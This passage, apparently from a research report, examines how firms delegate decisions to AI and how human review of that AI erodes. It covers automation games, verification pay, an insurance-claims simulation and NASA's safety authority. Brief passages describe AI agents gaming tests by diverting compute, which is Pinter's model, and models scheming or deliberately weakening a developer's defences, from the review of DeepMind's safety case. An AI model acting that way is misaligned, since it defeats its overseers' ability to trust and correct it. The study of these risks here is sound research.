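An obvious objection to using this game here is that it covers jobs and sales but not who makes decisions. If an insurer's managers control the rules for a system that settles 90 per cent of claims, the insurer would score 0.9 in the game but still have real authority over what it pays.

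The game can be read as a model of authority only if each automated task moves real authority over a decision to the AI system and the firms share the resulting loss. The equations stay the same, but $\ell$ now stands for that loss. The first condition fails if people keep control through rules or careful review. The second fails if the loss falls entirely on the firm that automated, because that firm then has an incentive to take all of it into account.

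For insurers, the shared loss might be a smaller pool of trained adjusters. An insurer that stops training juniors leaves fewer people for all insurers to hire if their AI systems fail. Let $h$ be the harm per task to the insurer itself and $g$ the harm that all insurers share:

$$\alpha_{\text{firm}} = \frac{s-h-g/N}{k}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{joint}} = \frac{s-h-g}{k}.$$

With $h$ = 0.2 and $g$ = 0.15, the total harm is again 0.35 and the joint optimum is still 35 per cent. But each of the five insurers now automates 47 per cent instead of 63, because it bears most of the harm itself. This holds only if managers notice that harm, which output figures can hide, as in the single-user model.

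Other models use different shared losses. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models people who delegate without checking and so lower the standards of knowledge on which everyone relies. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) considers AI agents that divert computing capacity from useful work, for example to pass a test without solving the problem behind it. The firm's owner has formal authority but cannot undo an agent's choice after the agent has carried it out. An economy-wide loss becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity.

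Pinter's model also has a balancing loop. When agents divert capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, and since the agents partly value profit, they divert less. The risk of a common loss weakens this loop and can make a second, high-diversion outcome possible. Pinter asked leading language models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates produced only the low-diversion outcome. Those values are informed guesses, so the result is weak evidence about actual firms.

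### What careful review costs

A firm could automate and still keep real authority by paying people to check the AI system's work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that this will look less and less worthwhile because computing keeps getting cheaper while checking takes human time. Firms therefore have a growing financial incentive to use unverified output. They note that the first widely adopted AI products generated chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

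In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon identified another difficulty, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. The pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary from Wharton, their business school.

Suppose a careful check takes an adjuster effort worth £2 and catches every error. The office can't see whether she checked, so it pays a bonus for each claim that turns out to have been decided correctly. If the AI system is wrong on 10 per cent of claims, checking raises her chance of earning the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least £20 to justify the effort. If the error rate is 1 per cent, it must be at least £200, and she also collects it on the 99 in 100 claims that the system got right by itself.

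If each error costs the office £1,000, the figures per claim are as follows.

| AI error rate | Effort of checking | Errors avoided by checking | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £2 | £100 | £20 |
| 1% | £2 | £10 | £200 |
| 0.1% | £2 | £1 | £2,000 |

At an error rate of 1 per cent, checking is worth five times the effort, but the office would lose £190 a claim by paying for it this way. In this example, the office stops reviewing claims once the error rate falls below about 4.5 per cent, although checking is still worthwhile down to 0.2 per cent.

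The example assumes that the office can pay the adjuster a bonus but cannot fine her. If it could fine her £200 for each error, she would check every claim and rarely be fined. The threat of losing a good salary has a similar effect, so the paradox should be weaker for well-paid permanent staff than for people paid by the task.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and workers are risk-neutral, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to $1/p$, where $p$ is the AI's error rate. Payment must also grow as $p$ falls under more elaborate rules that depend only on accuracy, but the proven minimum grows more slowly, with the logarithm of $1/p$ for risk-neutral workers.

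They propose planting errors. Suppose the office inserts a wrong draft into 2 per cent of files and pays an adjuster £100 for each one she corrects. Checking a file then earns her £2 on average, however reliable the AI system is. For 1,200 claims a week, this costs about £2,400, whereas the accuracy bonus would cost £240,000 at an error rate of 1 per cent. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because adjusters who can tell which drafts were planted will check only those.

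A simulation should let adjusters differ in how well they catch errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that arbitrarily small differences in this ability can produce sharply different behaviour. For example, with an error rate of 1 per cent and a bonus of £260, an adjuster who would catch 80 per cent of errors gains £2.08 on average from checking a claim, while one who would catch 75 per cent gains £1.95. If both value the effort of checking at an amount between these two figures, only the first will ever check.

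Some experimental evidence supports the drop in effort. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people tried less hard when the AI's prediction was confident, but also gave its predictions too little weight. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a similar problem among radiologists. The AI outperformed about three-quarters of them, but those who could use it did about as well on average as those who could not. A model in which careless reviewers accept every draft would miss this tendency to underweight the AI's predictions.

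### An experiment with bonuses

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested whether different pay would make people rely less on AI. They start from a rational worker who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the task herself. She accepts if

$$P_{\text{AI}} \;\ge\; P_{\text{H}} - \frac{\text{cost of effort}}{\text{reward}+\text{penalty}},$$

where $P_{\text{AI}}$ and $P_{\text{H}}$ are the chances that the AI and the worker are right. With a reward of 6p, no penalty and effort worth 1p, the last term is 0.17. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time will therefore accept the answers of an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. She has made no mistake about the AI, but her extra accuracy isn't worth the effort to her.

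In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or moved to another screen to choose one themselves. Holstein and colleagues divided them into three groups of 60:

- The group with no bonus earned 6p for each right answer.
- The group with a fixed bonus earned 3p for each right answer, plus 3p if they had chosen to solve it themselves.
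- The group with a targeted bonus earned 3p for each right answer, plus 6p for solving it themselves, but only on photographs where the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
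| Accuracy where the AI does better than people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Photographs completed, on average | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

The bonuses clearly changed what people clicked, but it is less clear that they changed how people thought. Many participants chose to solve the photograph and then entered the AI's answer. Some told the researchers that they did this to collect the bonus, but others may have agreed with the AI. Participants also accepted the AI's answer outright less often on photographs where the AI does better than people, yet accuracy on those photographs rose, which would be surprising if participants had ignored its answer.

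The accuracy gains are weaker evidence than the fall in acceptance. Overall accuracy was about one percentage point lower with the fixed bonus than with no bonus, and about one point higher with the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues report both differences as statistically significant, but the gain from the targeted bonus was only 0.09 standard deviations, which could easily occur by chance with 60 people in each group. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly, so an office with a backlog might prefer no bonus. Multiplying accuracy by photographs completed gives about 15 right answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16 with no bonus and 17 with the fixed one.

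A simulation of the claims office can use the acceptance rule instead of a fixed review rate. The rule also connects pay to skill erosion. When an adjuster loses skill, $P_{\text{H}}$ falls and the cost of effort rises, so the adjuster accepts more drafts.

### What sellers gain

The automation game takes the cost of AI as given, but most firms pay a price set by a seller. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a manufacturer that chooses both the AI's accuracy and its price. A simulation can do the same by adding the seller as a participant.

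Low introductory prices work because firms cannot recover what they have spent on integration. Suppose a seller first charges the five firms 0.1 per task, so they automate 83 per cent of tasks, and then raises the price to 0.5. The firms would have automated only 43 per cent if the price had been 0.5 from the start. But they have already paid for integration, so each keeps using AI until the price of AI plus the firm's share of the demand loss exceeds the wage, which happens at a price of 0.93. If hiring and training a replacement adds 0.2 per task, the seller can charge up to 1.13, which is more than the wage. This lock-in does not require skill loss or imitation, unlike the lock-in that follows a temporary price cut in Lambiotte's model.

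Firms that expect the price rise will automate less or insist on a long contract. The seller also can't raise its price far if customers can move to another AI system. The model therefore needs one cost for switching between sellers, which limits how far the price can rise, and another for returning to human work, which contributes to dependency. For example, an office could change sellers in a week and still be unable to settle its claims without AI.

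A model should treat switching costs and the introductory discount as assumptions, with a wide range of values for each. There is more direct evidence, from 2026, that sellers offer products that take over more of the work. *AI Agents and Consulting Service Pricing* (2026) describes consulting firms that used to sell their staff's hours and now also sell AI agents embedded in clients' systems. Catalini and colleagues likewise expect software companies to increasingly charge for results.

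How the seller charges affects how much delegation it wants. If it charges £100 a month for each adjuster who uses the system, it earns £6,000 from sixty adjusters and £2,500 from twenty-five, so its revenue falls as the office shrinks. If it charges £1.50 for each claim settled without an adjuster, it earns nothing while the system only drafts, but £5,850 a month once the system decides 900 small claims a week. The seller then has a reason to make the next group of claims easy to automate. In the automation game, this would lower $k$. Reducing $k$ from 1 to 0.8 raises each firm's automation from 63 to 79 per cent and the joint optimum from 35 to 44 per cent, so the gap between them also grows.

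Charging by results does not have to encourage careless delegation. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proposes a contract in which customers pay only for verified work, with liability for defects and fines for employees who approve defective output. The contract depends on someone verifying the work.

### Incentives that slow delegation

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) adds a risk charge to the cost of AI. The charge covers unreliable output, legal and regulatory exposure, and reputational damage, with weights that depend on the industry. In the automation game, a charge of 0.2 per task lowers each firm's automation from 63 to 43 per cent, and a charge of 0.63 stops it. A constant charge is a reasonable start, but liability, regulation and customer demand behave differently as AI improves.

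The model should count liability as the error rate multiplied by the damages the firm would have to pay. If an error costs 20 times the wage for one task and the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the charge is 0.2 times that wage. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the charge falls to 0.02, so liability discourages delegation less as AI improves. People make mistakes too, and Banerjee and Singh include a risk charge for human work. If adjusters are wrong 3 per cent of the time and the firm pays the same damages, the charge for human work is 0.6 and liability speeds up delegation. Liability slows delegation only where AI makes costlier errors or courts treat its errors more harshly. If the law moves some of the liability to the seller, the model should also let the seller raise its price.

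Regulation can limit $\alpha$ directly by reserving some decisions for people. How well this preserves skill depends on what people learn from. In *The Institutional Window* (2026), they learn only from cases where the AI fails, and the share of cases they must work on to keep their skill constant is

$$h_{\min} = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi f+\gamma}.$$

Here $f$ is the AI's failure rate, $\varphi$ is the speed of learning and $\gamma$ is the speed of skill loss. If the two speeds are equal, people must work on 91 per cent of cases when the AI fails 10 per cent of the time, and on 99 per cent when it fails 1 per cent of the time. Few firms would accept such high shares. But if checking a correct answer teaches half as much as dealing with a failure, the 99 per cent falls to 66 per cent.

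A rule that requires only a human signature is much cheaper to obey than one that requires a careful check, and it may preserve nothing except formal authority. According to Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, compulsory human review can create an illusion of control if the employer doesn't also change pay and accountability. In a model, a signature-only rule should add the cost of signing to each task but not automatically the benefit of a careful check.

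Some customers will pay more for a human decision, or leave if they can't have one. If all customers would pay 0.2 more per task, the effect is the same as a risk charge of 0.2. If only a minority would, there may be almost no effect. For example, an insurer that automates 63 per cent of its claims still has people handling the other 37 per cent, and can assign those people to the 30 per cent of customers who insist on a human. Companies sometimes return automated work to people. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2025 news report that the payments company Klarna was again recruiting people for customer service. To estimate the strength of customer demand from such a case, a modeller would need to know how many customers had complained or left, and how much of the work went back to people.

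## Modelling organisational habits and responses to failure

Firms cut human review to save money and because recent results have been good. When reviewers find no errors for weeks, their managers start to think that the AI system is safe and that checking it wastes time. But reviewers who check fewer decisions also find fewer errors, so each cut makes the record that seemed to justify it look better.

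### What a quiet week shows

Suppose the claims office's AI system now decides 1,000 claims a week and gets 0.2 per cent of them wrong. If adjusters review every decision and recognise every error, they find an average of two errors a week, and none in about 14 per cent of weeks. If they review a random tenth of the decisions, they find none in 82 per cent of weeks. The AI system's error rate has not changed, but a manager looking at the log sees weeks with no recorded errors become six times as common.

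A quiet week is also weaker evidence when fewer claims are reviewed. Suppose a software update makes the system ten times worse, so it gets 2 per cent of claims wrong. With 10 per cent of claims reviewed, the share of quiet weeks drops from 82 to 13 per cent, and the managers should notice within a month. With 1 per cent reviewed, it drops only from 98 to 82 per cent, and they could take several months to notice.

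### The loop as update rules

Let $r_t$ be the share of decisions that adjusters review in week $t$, $\varepsilon$ the AI system's error rate, and $F_t$ the number of errors they find. The number found is random:

$$F_t \sim \text{Binomial}(1000\,r_t,\ \varepsilon)$$

The managers then adjust review for the following week:

$$r_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \min(1,\ 1.1\,r_t) & \text{if } F_t \ge 1 \\ \max(0.01,\ r_t/1.1) & \text{if } F_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

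Adjusters raise review by a tenth after a week in which they find an error and undo one such rise after a quiet week, in which they find none, but they always check at least ten claims. When the error rate is 0.2 per cent, the chance of a quiet week is about $\exp(-2r)$, where $r$ is the share of claims reviewed, and it equals one half when review is at about 35 per cent. Above that level adjusters find errors in most weeks, so review tends to climb. Below it most weeks are quiet, so review tends to fall, which makes further quiet weeks more likely. The office therefore tends to settle into either high review or review near the ten-claim minimum.

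The rules are simple enough to calculate what a large number of runs would do.

| Starting review | AI error rate | Where review settles | Wrong decisions reaching customers per year after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% | About 98% on average | 2 |
| 50% | 0.2% | About 98%, in more than nine runs out of ten | 2 |
| 20% | 0.2% | 1%, in 98 runs out of 100 | 103 |
| Any | 0.05% | 1% | 26 |

In the third row, the log shows about one error a year while 103 wrong decisions reach customers.

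In the last row, a system with a quarter of the errors sends thirteen times as many wrong decisions to customers as the worse system does under full review, because even an office that checks everything now has mostly quiet weeks. Reducing review may still be worthwhile. At the earlier figures of £2 a check and £1,000 an error, checking every claim would cost about £104,000 a year and prevent £26,000 of errors. But the managers did not make that calculation, and their rule won't correct the level of review if conditions change. If the error rate later rose to 2 per cent, forty times its old level, 82 per cent of weeks would still be quiet at 1 per cent review, so review would stay there.

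Skill erosion strengthens the loop. If adjusters recognise only half the errors they look at, the boundary rises from a review rate of 35 per cent to 69 per cent. If they recognise fewer than about a third, review falls from any starting point.

The managers could eliminate the second outcome by adjusting review after every 500 claims that adjusters have checked, instead of after a set number of weeks. At an error rate of 0.2 per cent, the chance that all 500 are correct is 37 per cent, whether the office checks them in half a week or over a year. Review then rises from any starting point. At an error rate of 0.05 per cent, the chance is 78 per cent, and review falls from any starting point. The outcome now depends on the AI system's error rate and not on how much the office was already checking. The drawback is that review can be slow to adjust, since an office at 1 per cent review needs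 50 weeks to check 500 claims.

### Errors that return late or arrive together

Customers find some of the errors that adjusters miss. Suppose the managers treat a successful appeal like an error found by an adjuster. If customers promptly appealed against at least 35 per cent of wrong decisions, review could not collapse at an error rate of 0.2 per cent. But customers don't appeal against overpayments, so if half the errors are overpayments, about 70 per cent of wrongly refused customers would have to appeal to reach that share.

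Delay weakens this protection even when many people appeal. Suppose an office cuts review from 100 to 20 per cent, and half of the missed errors lead to appeals. If the appeals arrive at once, the office returns to full review in about seven months on the average path, after about 35 wrong decisions have reached customers. If the appeals take a year to arrive, those that managers receive during that year come from the period of full review, when there was almost nothing to appeal against, so they cut review to 1 per cent within ten months. Full review then takes about three and a half years to return, and more than 300 wrong decisions reach customers in the meantime.

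Errors can also be correlated. Suppose the AI system makes the same number of errors as before, but they all come from misreading policy clauses. About once in twenty weeks, it misreads a clause and gets 40 claims wrong that week. Even full review then finds no errors in 95 per cent of weeks, so the managers cut review whatever level they start from, and one bad week raises it by only a tenth.

Reviewing a small sample of decisions is much better at revealing errors that share a cause than at finding independent ones. An office that reviews a tenth of its decisions finds only a tenth of the independent errors, but it has a 98.5 per cent chance of noticing at least one of 40 related errors, and it can then search for the rest. If it reviews 1 per cent, the chance is 33 per cent. A modeller should therefore let managers respond to the cause of an error as well as to the number of errors, or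 the simulation will understate how well sampling works.

### Drift in older safety research

Safety researchers described this pattern long before offices had AI systems. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described people working within three boundaries: bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accident. As managers try to avoid bankruptcy and staff try to avoid overwork, together they push the work towards the accident boundary. Managers can see the risk of bankruptcy in the accounts, and staff can feel when they are overworked, but often nobody can tell where the accident boundary is until someone crosses it.

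The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) how the standard itself can move. Engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. When it did, they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and each safe return made similar damage look more normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In a simulation it needs one more rule:

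$$n_{t+1} = n_t + 0.2\,(x_t - n_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the error rate in month $t$ and $n_t$ is the rate that managers have come to regard as normal. Suppose they investigate whenever errors exceed normal by 0.1 percentage points, and the true rate rises by 0.01 points a month. The rate they regard as normal stays about 0.05 points below the true rate, so they never investigate. After five years, the error rate has risen from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent. If they had compared errors with a fixed standard of 0.2 per cent, they would have investigated within the first year.

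Nelson Repenning and John Sterman described a related trap in manufacturing firms in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001). Managers who need more output can tell people to skip maintenance, training and improvement. Output rises at once and capability declines later, so the shortcut seems to work. If adjusters spend a tenth of their time deciding practice files without AI, dropping the practice raises output by 11 per cent. If the lost practice then reduces output by 2 per cent a month, the gain is gone by the sixth month. A manager who sees only the falling output will look for something else to skip.

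Cooke (2003) argues in *Learning from Incidents* that encouraging people to report more incidents leads an organisation to improve continuously and so lowers the risk of disaster. A simulation that includes this feedback loop needs separate variables for incidents and reports, because otherwise an office where staff have become afraid to report problems will look the same as one with fewer problems.

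### Simulating an arrangement of authority at NASA

The most instructive precedent for this kind of simulation is a case of people overseeing other people, NASA's space shuttle safety programme. After Challenger was lost in 1986, a commission put part of the blame on a "silent safety" system that lacked staff, independence and authority. When Columbia broke up in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a much stronger programme but found only the remains of a once robust one. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, observe that the programme had kept its name but that most of its important functions had disappeared or passed to contractors. NASA's safety staff had little of the authority they formally held.

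The Board recommended an Independent Technical Authority to separate decisions about safety requirements from the pressure to launch on time. NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated parts of it to senior engineers called technical warrant holders. They decided, for instance, whether to grant a waiver, which lets a shuttle fly without meeting a requirement. Engineers within the projects, called trusted agents, helped them.

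NASA then asked a group at MIT to help assess the plan. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes the group's earlier model of the Columbia accident. In that small model, successful launches raise expectations, which increase the pressure to launch more. Fixing problems leads to complacency, and managers cut safety work. Accidents usually take years to follow, so each cut looks harmless and leads to another. Simulated risk repeatedly rises unnoticed and then falls back. The lesson was to examine safety most carefully when a programme seems to be going very well.

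In a larger version of the model, giving more work to contractors barely changed the risk up to a tipping point, where NASA could no longer oversee the contractors and combine their work. Beyond that point, risk rose steeply. This result bears on delegation to AI. An organisation approaching such a tipping point would get no warning from its accident record.

#### Structure

The group first analysed the new authority on paper. It defined the hazard as poor engineering and management decisions that lead to an accident, listed the requirements NASA would have to meet to prevent it, and matched each requirement to whoever was responsible for it. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) describes some of the gaps this exposed. Engineers had no way to complain about the warrant holders, because the warrant holders were part of every channel for complaints. Nobody was responsible for making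 sure that managers and engineers learned to use hazard analyses.

The group next asked how each part of the arrangement could fail. The authority might approve something unsafe, forbid something safe, take too long to decide, or make good decisions that had no effect on what NASA built and flew. In the last case it would have lost its real authority, which a designer who looks only at the rules will miss. The group found about 250 risks, including all of the roughly 100 that NASA had identified in its own analysis, though NASA may have considered and discarded some of the others.

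About three-quarters of the 250 risks corresponded to variables in the simulation, which consisted of nine connected submodels:

- the level of risk
- the launch rate
- the shuttles' age and maintenance
- management's perception of success
- the resources given to safety
- safety staff and their skills
- the quality of safety work
- learning from incidents
- the new authority itself

Dulac and colleagues tested each submodel alone before joining them. For example, the submodel for safety resources had to produce a constant level of resources when budget and schedule pressure were removed. They drew on Leveson's long association with NASA, interviews with staff, accident reports and the plan for the authority.

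#### Runs and results

The group ran the model 200 times over 1,000 simulated months. For each run, it randomly varied the numbers describing the authority by up to 30 per cent either way. The runs fell into two categories.

The authority succeeded in more than 75 per cent of the runs. Its effectiveness and credibility quickly reached their maximum, then slipped as people began to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources elsewhere. The decline levelled off, and risk stayed low for most of the run.

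In the remaining runs the authority began equally well but then collapsed because it had too few staff, too little support or too little power over operations. The accidents that followed frightened managers into spending more on safety, but by then the warrant holders had lost so much credibility that the money did little good. The warrant holders were overwhelmed with problems and issued large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttles flying, so the authority still formally existed but had become a way of approving exceptions.

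The 75 per cent figure depends on the starting values and on the choice of 30 per cent, so it should not be read as an estimate of NASA's chance of success. A wider range could have given a different split. The useful finding is that moderate changes in staffing and support separated an authority that lasted from one that failed.

The runs also showed which measurements would give NASA time to act. The number of accumulated waivers was a good sign of danger but rose only once risk was climbing fast. The number of incidents under investigation responded sooner and also pointed to a bottleneck. At first, investigators handle extra incidents by working faster, which contains the problem. Past a certain workload they cut corners, their fixes fail and the incidents return. Suppose a review unit can investigate 20 incidents a week properly and 24 arrive. If rushing causes a quarter of its cases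 to come back, the weekly load settles at 32, and it will go higher if the extra load makes the unit rush more.

The best early sign may have been whether the authority could keep attracting excellent engineers, because they know which jobs carry prestige. In the claims office, the equivalent would be whether the best adjusters apply to join the team that reviews the AI system or try to leave that team.

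#### Recommendations and later work

The group recommended that NASA set up a continuous process for learning and for adjusting the authority between its periodic assessments. The bottleneck was a reason to spread technical decisions over more people. Dulac and colleagues also warned that the trusted agents were a weak point. Separate budgets and managers protected the warrant holders from schedule pressure, but the trusted agents who helped them still had project work to do. An AI review team that depends on the sales department for its information would have the same problem. The group thought NASA should assess some things immediately, including whether its people supported the authority at all, but could wait to assess the supply of successors to the first warrant holders.

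Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007), in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis*, applied the method to NASA's development of new spacecraft after interviewing 44 employees. In the simulations, enforcing the schedule very aggressively changed the completion time by less than 2 per cent but greatly reduced safety. Giving safety work a higher priority lowered costs because engineers had less to redo. Giving safety staff more power in design decisions made the spacecraft much safer and only slightly slower and more expensive to build.

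The simulated collapse was never compared with a real one, so these results don't show that the model was right about NASA. According to the 2007 report, the agency was also reorganising so quickly that the model of the authority already needed updating. But a firm that plans to let a small team overrule its AI system can still use the method. It can simulate the team before appointing it, vary its staffing, powers and independence, and see in which runs the team ends up approving everything.

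### When failures pull authority back

Under the claims office's rules, review increases by a tenth after a bad week, but real managers often react late and all at once. *When Task Structure Is Ignored* (2026) includes this reaction in a system dynamics model of firms adopting generative AI.

The simulated firm divides its limited resources between two activities. The first, task appropriation, means understanding a task, specifying it, setting up ways to measure it and redesigning the work around it. The second is making delegation to AI possible. In the claims office, task appropriation would include writing down what counts as a valid water-damage claim, and making delegation possible would include connecting the AI system to the payment software.

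The model treats attempted delegation, actual use and effective execution separately, so a firm can use AI heavily without getting much done. It also tracks trust, the freedom of local teams to change how they work, the backlog at the central office that supports AI use, and "risk debt", which builds up when delegation outpaces appropriation. Governance responds to risk debt after a delay, usually too late to prevent the build-up.

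Three regimes appear in the simulations:

| Regime | What happens | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Safe scaling | Appropriation comes first and delegation grows on top of it | Adjusters define and test each type of claim before the AI system decides it |
| Centralisation spiral | Hidden risk leads to a clampdown, and a backlog forms at the centre | After a scandal, head office must approve every change, and requests wait for months |
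| Delegation treadmill | Activity is high and yields little | The AI system handles most claims, but adjusters spend their days repairing its decisions |

To see when each regime occurs, the modellers varied two parameters at a time and mapped the results. They also used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into equal slices and draws from each slice once, so a limited number of runs covers every range evenly. Safe scaling occurred under a wider range of conditions when a larger share of resources went to appropriation. The larger share helped most when hype was high or when the firm's governance tolerated little risk.

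Impact often peaked at an intermediate division of resources. To see why in a toy calculation, suppose a firm puts a share $a$ of its effort into preparing tasks and the rest into handing them over, and that useful output is proportional to $a(1-a)$, because a task needs both. Output is highest at an even split. It is 36 per cent lower if the firm puts four-fifths of its effort into either activity, and zero if it puts no effort into one of them.

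The centralisation spiral provides the kind of balancing loop Jedlička found missing from scenarios of gradual disempowerment, because a failure can return authority to people. However, they may not be the people who had it before. In the claims office, authority that adjusters lost to the AI system would go to a head-office committee that has never settled a claim. In the model, the clampdown also slows learning, so the firm may be no better prepared when it next tries to delegate.

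The model generates typical patterns but does not estimate how common they are. Whether people regain control after failures in a simulation depends largely on three settings: how long the damage stays hidden, how strongly managers react, and whether anyone still has the skill to take the work back.

### Over-reliance as a precursor to a later failure

Drift can also matter because of the system that comes next. AI developers face this problem too, since they use their own models for research and safety work. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument with evidence) that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims the model's developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the necessary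 abilities.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining DeepMind's safety case that a model was incapable of scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes routes by which a model directly causes severe harm from "precursor pathways" that first weaken a developer's defences. A misaligned model could weaken them deliberately. Staff could also weaken them by relying on AI too much and letting their safety practices drift, and a later model could then exploit the weakness. Tests of the current model's stealth and situational awareness cannot rule out this route through staff behaviour, because it requires neither ability.

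The claims office shows how such a pathway would enter a simulation. Its present AI system makes few, scattered errors, so nothing terrible happens when managers let the share of claims they review fall from 10 to 1 per cent over a year. The supplier then replaces the system with a better one, which has a flaw that spoils 40 claims in one week. The fall in review has cut the office's chance of noticing the flaw that week from 98.5 to 33 per cent. Testing either AI system on its own would not reveal this, because the damage done under the first system is the office's habit of light review. The modeller therefore has to carry the state of the organisation over from one system to the next, rather than restarting each run with fresh, attentive reviewers.

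Barrett and colleagues identified this pathway through group brainstorming and analysis, not by measuring drift at Google DeepMind. Their claim that ordinary failures can be severe has firmer support. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software deployment sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, a single change got through ordinary checks and took effect in a system with wide reach, without anyone hiding anything.

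They also doubt that people can oversee AI systems the way they oversee employees. AI systems produce more work, and produce it faster, than people can read, and many copies may make the same mistake at once. Reviewers may also get tired, run short of time or trust the machine too much. They therefore think that testing a model is not enough without separate evidence about the organisation that uses it.

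They recommend that a developer reassess a safety case when it updates the model, when tests show a jump in capability, when the model gets new uses or when new threats emerge. A slow fall in review from 10 to 1 per cent would trigger none of these, so the developer would also have to set a minimum level of review and reassess the case whenever its staff reviewed less than that.

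## Simulating with language-model agents and with human players

In the models so far, the modeller writes the rules people use to make decisions. For example, the claims managers raise review by a tenth after any week in which adjusters find an error, whatever the error is. A modeller could instead give each week's log to a language model, tell it to act as the head of claims and ask how much to review next week. A real manager could also play the part for an afternoon. Either might respond in ways the rule doesn't allow, such as asking what caused the errors, complaining to the supplier or cutting review because the budget is due on Friday.

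This richer behaviour makes causes harder to find. If review collapses in a simulation with language-model agents, the cause could be the quiet weeks, the wording of the instructions or something about insurance managers in the model's training data. Zeng and colleagues think such simulations are closer to stage plays, which produce stories but no explanations. This criticism is too harsh for simulations with simple, fixed payoffs, because a modeller can compare their results with a theory.

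### When the threat of leaving keeps a leader honest

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) presents a theory and a simulation of groups whose members hand their decisions to a leader to share a cost. For example, several small clinics might let one of them run a billing system for all. Each member pays less as the group grows, but the leader can exploit the others for private gain, and their only defence is to leave.

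A group of $m$ members, including the leader, splits a cost $\kappa$ equally in every round. Ordinary members also lose $\ell$ each per round by giving up direct control, so joining benefits them only if the group is large enough for the saving, $\kappa-\kappa/m$, to cover $\ell$.

Members commit themselves for $L$ rounds at a time. A leader who exploits one member gains $d$ in each of those rounds. The member then leaves with probability $\alpha$, which is the chance of noticing multiplied by the chance of leaving after noticing. If the member leaves, the leader's share of the cost rises by

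$$\frac{\kappa}{m-1}-\frac{\kappa}{m}=\frac{\kappa}{m(m-1)} .$$

This loss shrinks quickly as the group grows. Losing one member of three raises the leader's share by half, while losing one of thirty raises it by about 3 per cent. After each round, the arrangement continues with probability $\delta$. The leader stays honest if the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

$$\alpha\,\frac{\delta^L}{1-\delta}\,\frac{\kappa}{m(m-1)} \;\ge\; d\,\frac{1-\delta^L}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m(m-1)\;\le\;\frac{\alpha\,\kappa\,\delta^L}{d\,(1-\delta^L)} .$$

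Suppose the exit probability is 0.5, the shared cost 30, the continuation probability 0.95 and the gain from exploitation 1. For a five-round commitment, the right-hand side is 51.3. Since 7 × 6 = 42 and 8 × 7 = 56, the largest accountable group has seven members. For ten rounds the right-hand side is 22.4, and the largest accountable group has five.

| Commitment | Group size | Leader's gain from exploiting one member | Leader's expected loss | Does the leader stay honest? |
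|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 7 | 4.5 | 5.5 | Yes |
| 5 rounds | 8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | No |
| 10 rounds | 5 | 8.0 | 9.0 | Yes |
| 10 rounds | 6 | 8.0 | 6.0 | No |

Thirty people who all want honest leaders would therefore need at least five groups with the shorter commitment and six with the longer one. The theorem shows that such a division is possible if groups of that size are also worth joining, but not that people will find this division or keep to it.

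The theory also assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves. If the leader could fill the place after one more commitment period, the loss would last only five rounds, and the size limit in the first example would fall from seven to three.

### Thirty agents over twenty epochs

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran the game with thirty agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. They did ten runs of twenty epochs, with five rounds per epoch. In half the runs, one randomly chosen agent began as everyone's leader, while in the rest all the agents began on their own. Between epochs, leaders could resign, members could leave, and free agents could join a group or volunteer to lead one.

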